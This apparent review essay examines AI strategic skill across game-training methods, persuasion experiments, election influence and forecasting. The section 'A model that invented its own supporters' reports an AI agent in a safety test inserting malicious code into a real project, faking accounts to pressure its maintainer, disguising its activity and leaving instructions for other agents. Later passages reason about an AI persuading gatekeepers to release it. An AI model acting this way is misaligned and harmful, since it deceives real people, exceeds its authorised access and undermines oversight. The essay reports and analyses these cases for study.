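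A model trained on poker against a fixed opponent scored exactly zero in every other game. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but zeros in all the other games could also mean the model no longer wrote moves in a form the games accepted.

*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for understanding the opponent. Before each move, the model wrote down what the opponent had been trying to do, what the opponent expected it to do, what it intended to do, and what the opponent would do next. Another copy of the model scored the first two statements against the opponent's private reasoning and the prediction against the opponent's actual move. Training combined the average of these three scores with the result of the game. In the small version of Hanabi, removing this reward eliminated the improvement over the baseline.

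This reward encourages foresight only about the opponent's next move. It also requires access to the opponent's private reasoning during training, which a human opponent wouldn't provide.

The table shows scores out of 100 in three games that neither training method had used. For Connect Four and Leduc Hold'em, they are averages of the scores for moving first and second:

| Model | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em | Harder Hanabi |
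|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 61 | 59 | 56 |
| Qwen3-4B with MARSHAL | 69 | 68 | 66 |
| Qwen3-4B with Strat-Reasoner | 73 | 68 | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 58 | 68 | 65 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained | 85 | 88 | 73 |

With either kind of training, the small model matched or outperformed a model from the same family eight times its size. GPT-5-mini, which had neither kind of training, still did better in all three games. Connect Four is the best test of lookahead of the three, because both players see the whole board and the opponent was a tree-search program. The small model may have improved at it by looking further ahead or by noticing immediate threats more reliably.

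### Rewarding the reasoning itself

A model can also win by learning tricks that work in only one game. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning. They multiplied the usual win-or-loss signal by a score from 0 to 1 for how general the reasoning was, then added 0.2 times a score from −1 to 1 for how well the reasoning developed during the game.

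Suppose a win is worth 1. If the model compared cases and calculated expected values, and its analysis deepened from turn to turn, the win counts as 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. If it relied on a rule such as "fold with the lowest card" and repeated itself, the win counts as 1 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the model learns to avoid what it did. The same multiplication also removes most of the penalty for losing through shallow reasoning.

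Feng and colleagues measured the benefits of training on games in maths, general knowledge and programming. After training on tic-tac-toe, poker and a simple negotiation game, a version of Qwen3-4B improved its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 20 percent, or from three to six of the 30 problems. This suggests that games can teach reasoning that is useful elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the model anticipates a rival's moves any better.

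### Playbooks written after practice

A model can also learn from practice without any change to its network. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), models played ten games against themselves, read the records and wrote a strategy playbook for later games. With a playbook for the game it was playing, GPT-5-mini gained an average of 51 Elo points across three hidden-role games, Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance. That is enough to raise a 50 percent chance of winning to 57 percent.

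Most of the gain came from Werewolf, where the werewolves' share of wins rose from 37 to 67 percent. After further rounds of practice and revision, it fell to between 47 and 55 percent. Playbooks based on other games didn't help GPT-5-mini and made Qwen3-32B somewhat worse. The opponents were always copies of the same model without a playbook, so the gains may not hold against different models or people.

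Advice that a model wrote without playing could make play much worse. Under one such playbook, GPT-5-mini's spies in Resistance were to sabotage every mission that included both of them. This exposed them both, and their win rate fell from 33 percent to 2 percent. Ten practice games might have revealed the problem, since it depended on how the other players would respond.

### Learning whom to trust in a simulated city

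*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents could learn to deceive and to resist deception on a simplified map of New York City. The 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach their destinations, while 100 "Red" agents, whose identities were hidden, tried to talk them into passing billboards. After each of ten rounds, the researchers sorted examples of behaviour into desirable and undesirable, and trained both sides to produce more of the desirable kind.

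The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0 percent (69 of 150) before training to 57.3 percent (86 of 150) in the last round. That was the best of the ten rounds, and results went up and down between rounds, so part of the increase could be luck. Even in the safest round, 70.7 percent of Blue agents passed a billboard.

The agents rejected more than 90 percent of harmful suggestions when they heard them. But of those that rejected a first suggestion, 84.6 percent still ended up at a billboard. This looks like a failure to stick to a plan, because the agents could recognise bad advice but lost track of their route as more of it arrived. Susceptibility was 56.6 percent among agents that met one Red and 94.8 percent among those that met several. Persuasion may not explain the whole difference, because an agent that wandered longer would meet more Reds and pass more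 billboards anyway.

Later Blue agents also became more willing to follow good advice from other Blues, so they hadn't just learned to ignore everyone. All the agents came from one family of models and used one map. The opponents changed as training continued, but the experiment doesn't show whether the Blues could resist a different model or find their way around another city.

### Why self-play can fail with people

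A trained agent's habits suit the partners and rivals it trained with. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated a freight market in which haulage companies and customers bargained over prices. One program, trained to bargain as a haulage company with no competitors, did better than all eight rivals when haulage companies were scarce. When customers were scarce, it found a customer in only 16 percent of negotiations, down from 62 percent in a balanced market, because customers could choose cheaper rivals.

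A second version, trained against competitors, found customers more than 91 percent of the time in every market. But it charged much less, and earned about as much per negotiation as the first version when customers were scarce. Neither program was a language model, but a language model trained in one-to-one negotiations could develop the same weakness.

In two-player zero-sum games, well-designed self-play avoids this problem. If each player keeps responding to the average of the other's past play, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. This is why responding to all earlier levels worked better in Colonel Blotto than responding only to the latest one. An equilibrium strategy is also safe against strangers. The players have no reason to develop a private code, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other.

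Partners have a reason to develop a private code. In Hanabi, you rely on a few hints from your partner about your own cards. Suppose a hint about colour could mean "play this card" or "keep this card". Two copies of an agent do equally well with either meaning as long as they both use the same one, so self-play may settle on either. If each is equally likely, the agent has a 1 in 2 chance of matching a person who reads the hint as "play". With ten such independent choices, the chance of matching on all of them is 1 in 1,024. Yuan and colleagues scored their Hanabi players with copies of themselves, so the improvement doesn't show that the players would understand a human partner.

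The same difficulty made Meta's self-trained Diplomacy program a poor ally for people. Cicero's planning method, piKL, reduced the problem by penalising departures from typical human play. When two conventions are equally valuable, this penalty favours the one people already use. For example, if 90 percent of people take a hint to mean "play", the agent starts with that interpretation and has good reason to keep it, because its partner probably shares it.

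The penalty depends on a good model of how people behave. Cicero's designers had a large archive of human games, but few negotiations leave such detailed records. Language models have at least learned from human writing, and the training method in the New York simulation discourages them from moving too far from their original behavior. But that behavior only approximates how people would act, and it may be too agreeable, as the simulated landlord was.

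### How much comes from better models?

Newer general models have improved play more than most of these additions have. GPT-5-mini beat the specially trained small models in the games in the table, and GPT-6 Astra's rating in Clocktower Bench is 580 points above that of GPT-5.4, released six months earlier. The best playbooks added 51 points. The two figures come from different games and opponents, so they are only roughly comparable.

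Specialised programs can still beat language models in a narrow setting. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues compared nine language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, with their two strongest bargaining programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. However, the models could all run on a single workstation, and one often failed to answer within the 90-second limit, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

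The effects of search and training are also hard to separate from those of better models, because reasoning models have already learned through training to consider alternatives before they answer. A fairer test would give one model the same amount of computing for either longer reasoning or an explicit search, and have both versions negotiate with people they hadn't trained with. The experimenters could then change a consequence several turns away, such as whether a landlord will need a reference from the tenant next year. If search extends the model's planning, the version with search should change its first message more often than the version with longer reasoning.

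## Does skill in games carry over to live politics and real institutions?

Search, training and newer models have all improved play in games, which have fixed rules and a score that can be counted. A model advising a party leader would have neither. Researchers can first ask whether its skill carries over even to an unfamiliar game, before asking whether it would carry over to politics.

### Fifty new games

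A model can't have memorised the solution to a game invented after its training. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. It produced 12,351 games, and 2,000 passed automatic checks that they were reasonably short and fair. From these, the team chose 50 that were as different from each other as possible.

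One of the games uses a deck of eight cards. Each player gets three cards and ten chips. Between two rounds of betting, a player can look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 percent chance of having to pay a chip. Both players then draw another card, and if either holds a pair, they secretly choose between Press, Hold and Bluff. Each final hand scores the sum of its cards' ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

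Twelve models played 40,412 matches. In each match, two models played a single deal, then replayed it with their seats swapped. They remembered nothing from earlier deals. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how many more chips one will gain than the other. GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of 0.72, GPT-5.4 had 0.64, and the much older Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56.

The small gap between the top two is surprising, because Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.4 in Clocktower Bench. One reason may be that the betting games leave the best models little room to improve. The team calculated the equilibrium for 27 of the games, and the five strongest models tested against it broke even. Blood on the Clocktower also depends on talk, which the betting games don't include. A model can evidently get much better at Blood on the Clocktower while barely improving at the betting games.

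### Is there a general strategic ability?

Most of the differences between models were consistent across the 50 games. Variation from particular models suiting particular games was about a third as large as variation in overall strength, or about two-thirds as large with Llama excluded.

The ranking also carried over to new games. Shadarevian and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.96 for ten more betting games and 0.83 for ten games without betting. The team then built six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The combined ranking of ten models across these six games had a correlation of 0.95 with the original ranking.

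This is good evidence that skill carries over between small games, but weaker evidence of a specifically strategic ability. When models range from Llama 3.3 to Astra, almost any hard test will put them in roughly the same order. The team tried to rule out general ability as the explanation by controlling for each model's score on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by which answers users prefer. The correlation was still 0.90, although with so few models it could plausibly be as low as 0.34. But LMArena is a poor measure of reasoning, because users may prefer an answer for its tone. Controlling for mathematics or programming scores would be a better test. Even in the negotiation, the models had one opponent, fixed rules and a score.

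Lookahead probably accounts for some of the best models' lead in the study. The team measured how much the relative value of a player's options depends on what happens later in the deal. For example, a raise may be better than a call if the opponent goes on to draw a card, and worse if they don't. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of games where later events mattered least, and 5.0 in the third where they mattered most. Higher stakes in the more complex games explain part of the increase, and weak models often just misjudged how good their cards were. But the strongest models also differed most from each other in hard games where later events mattered.

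When a model's written reasoning dealt more with planning, it won more chips in the games that required planning, but more reasoning about the opponent brought no such gain. The models could use information about an opponent when they had it. Against programmed opponents, GPT-5.4 played 81 percent of the way from the worst response to the best, and this rose to about 100 percent when it was told the opponent's exact strategy. As in the hide-and-seek experiments, the difficulty was finding out what the opponent would do, and a single deal gives a player very little evidence of that.

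### Persuading a stranger in fourteen minutes

Outside games, researchers have studied persuasion in conversation more than any other political skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared AI systems with several groups of people. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again.

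AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and could win cash prizes. They then spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

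Hackenburg and colleagues eliminated the AI's advantage over coached debaters only when they held it to similar message lengths and writing speeds. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims closely predicted persuasion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did.

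So the AI won mostly by giving more information. The researchers had told it to rely on information, and a typical conversation had only six exchanges. A persuader can present many facts without predicting the other person's replies, and the experiment didn't require any planning beyond the conversation.

Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in other experiments, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. A campaign would therefore have to consider when to talk to voters as well as what to tell them.

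### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without saying it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

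Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make users listen to a political argument.

The two groups differed in more than secrecy, so the contrast does not show that patient influence fails and direct argument works. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. Somebody who raised it twice in eight weeks may have read a few paragraphs on it, while people in the third group had a whole conversation. The 21 points may also include an effect that would fade within months, as it did in the Oxford experiments.

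The covert chatbot had no real plan either, and just followed one standing instruction. A human lobbyist with eight weeks might spend the first three winning a person's trust, find out which friends they listen to, and save the best argument for the week of the vote. Neither experiment allowed this kind of planning, so we can learn a lot from them about how much argument people hear, but little about influence planned over time.

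Researchers could test whether planning helps a chatbot influence people by having two chatbots hold the same number of openly political conversations with each participant. One would choose each message for its immediate effect, while the other would keep notes and try to maximise agreement at the end of the eighth week. If planning helps, the second chatbot should do worse than the first in some early conversations but better at the end.

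### Why persuasive models didn't decide an election

Spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the elections. Republicans sponsored most of the ads, but the Democrats won by a landslide.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans. Instead, polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because polling errors have many other causes, and the polls would already have included any voters the advertisements won over earlier. The advertisements are also weak evidence about AI's strategic skill, because a campaign that uses AI to make a video of an opponent defacing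 a Bible still leaves the strategy to its human staff.

Conversations by text message are closer to the experiments. A Democratic firm quoted in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If each text went to a different voter and each conversation moved that voter by 13 points, as in the Oxford experiments, the average shift among everyone the firm contacted would be only 0.15 points, and about 0.02 after some months.

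This supports the view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching voters, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI and $100 with traditional methods. That saving would be useful to campaigns but would fall far short of giving them control over elections.

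Low response rates matter less when a decision depends on a few people. A minister who needs five votes doesn't have to persuade an electorate, and many institutions let one official approve a contract or a change to shared software. AISI found a model trying to influence a decision of this kind.

### A model that invented its own supporters

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed at first, then tried to get in by adding malicious code to a real open-source project. In October, AISI (2026) described how the model had created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept.

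ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, and that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. When somebody publicly questioned one model's code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

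This is real adversarial behaviour towards a person, carried out over several steps. The maintainer's approval was useful to Mythos 5 only for what it would make possible later. The fake accounts also suggest some reasoning about what the maintainer would believe, because a request looks more trustworthy when several apparently independent people support it. A model on the internet can invent teammates, a move no experimenter had listed, whereas the Demon in Clocktower has to work with the ones it is dealt.

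However, the model may have been copying a known trick. In an attack on the compression software XZ Utils, discovered in 2024, somebody used apparently fake accounts to press an overworked maintainer to accept help. The attacker earned the maintainer's trust by making useful contributions for about two years, then added a hidden weakness. Mythos 5 pressed a stranger for approval within a single test. The human attacker followed a plan far more persistently, and only the human attacker's code was accepted.

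Mythos 5's behaviour in later simulated repetitions of the test suggests that it reasoned poorly about the people involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model that treats a maintainer as simulated has little reason to consider that he might warn others or report the accounts.

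Anthropic restarted the episode from one point in the record to see what different models would do next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. These figures measure how willing the models were to attack, which may have little to do with how well they could plan an attack. A more cautious model might be better at deceiving people but choose not to deceive them.

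During the incident, Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and tools. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that later agents found and followed the instructions. A plan can therefore outlast the agent that started it, even if no single agent remembers all of it.

### How much of politics can anybody predict?

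A plan that depends on other people's reactions is limited by how predictable those reactions are, and errors compound when each step depends on the one before. Forecasting tournaments measure part of the ability to predict such reactions, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a government a 70 percent chance of falling scores 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.09 if it falls, while always answering 50 percent earns 0.25.

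The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, it reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty (lower is better). If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with plausible dates from December 2025 to January 2028. Those scores are too old to show whether superforecasters still lead in late 2026. They also cover economic figures and other subjects besides politics, so a model could match superforecasters overall and still be worse at predicting elections.

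Even a perfect forecaster might not look much better than a good one. Suppose every question in a tournament concerns an event with a true probability of 80 percent. Somebody who knows this will score 0.8 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 0.2 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.16 on average, while somebody who always says 70 percent will score 0.17. In real tournaments nobody knows the true probabilities, so we can't tell from the scores how close the best people are to the limit. Combining forecasts is a partial test. If adding a model's forecasts to the superforecasters' consistently improves on the superforecasters alone, they can't have been at the limit.

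Tournaments score forecasts of what will happen, but a strategist also needs to judge what would happen if she acted differently. A minister may not know whether her budget will pass but still be right that a concession to one faction would raise its chances from 40 to 60 percent. Such judgements are hard to score because she either makes the concession or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

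### Is there a ceiling on strategic skill?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that a machine far more intelligent than people might have. One is strategizing, which includes forecasting and planning to reach distant goals against intelligent opposition. Another is social manipulation, which might allow a confined AI to talk its human gatekeepers into releasing it.

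The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI can surpass people in forecasting and persuasion by as much as it has in chess. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that chess is unusual because human limitations matter so much there. In forecasting and persuasion, they think much of the remaining error comes from chance and people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

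Hackenburg and colleagues' results count against the general claim that people are near the limit of persuasion. World-champion debaters had money, preparation and coaching, and they still lost. The narrower prediction about people's own interests has survived so far, mostly because the experiments barely test it. People lose nothing by changing their answer about a policy. In one experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and they gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking to an AI than after talking to a professional canvasser. That was real money, but very little, and they may have been glad to support the charity. The software maintainer, who had more to lose by giving in, refused.

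Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that the AI's lead vanished when it had to write at human speed, which suggests that it led by writing more rather than by understanding people better. But Bostrom treats a mind that works like a human one but much faster as a form of superintelligence, so an advantage from speed still counts. A human negotiator won't be able to hold the machine to 54 words a message.

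Speed also lets a machine make more attempts. Suppose each of 100 gatekeepers has a 2 percent chance of giving in. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87 percent, and the machine doesn't need to predict which one. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of raising the alarm, somebody will almost certainly do so. Whether the plan works then depends on whether someone gives in before someone raises the alarm, and on whether the gatekeepers talk to each other.

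The argument from chance is stronger for forecasting than for strategy. Nobody can predict the next card in poker, but DeepStack still beat professionals comfortably by making better decisions under that uncertainty. Even if political events were nearly as unpredictable as cards, a player who was better at deciding what to risk could still have an advantage.

However, DeepStack played tens of thousands of hands, so a small advantage on each had time to add up. A government may face a particular crisis only once. If you win 52 percent of contests, your advantage will hardly show in one of them, but you will win the majority of 1,001 about 90 percent of the time. An AI system that handles thousands of small negotiations is therefore more likely to benefit from modest skill than one that advises on a single war. But the people it deals with can change the rules or exclude it, which poker players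 can't do in the middle of a match.
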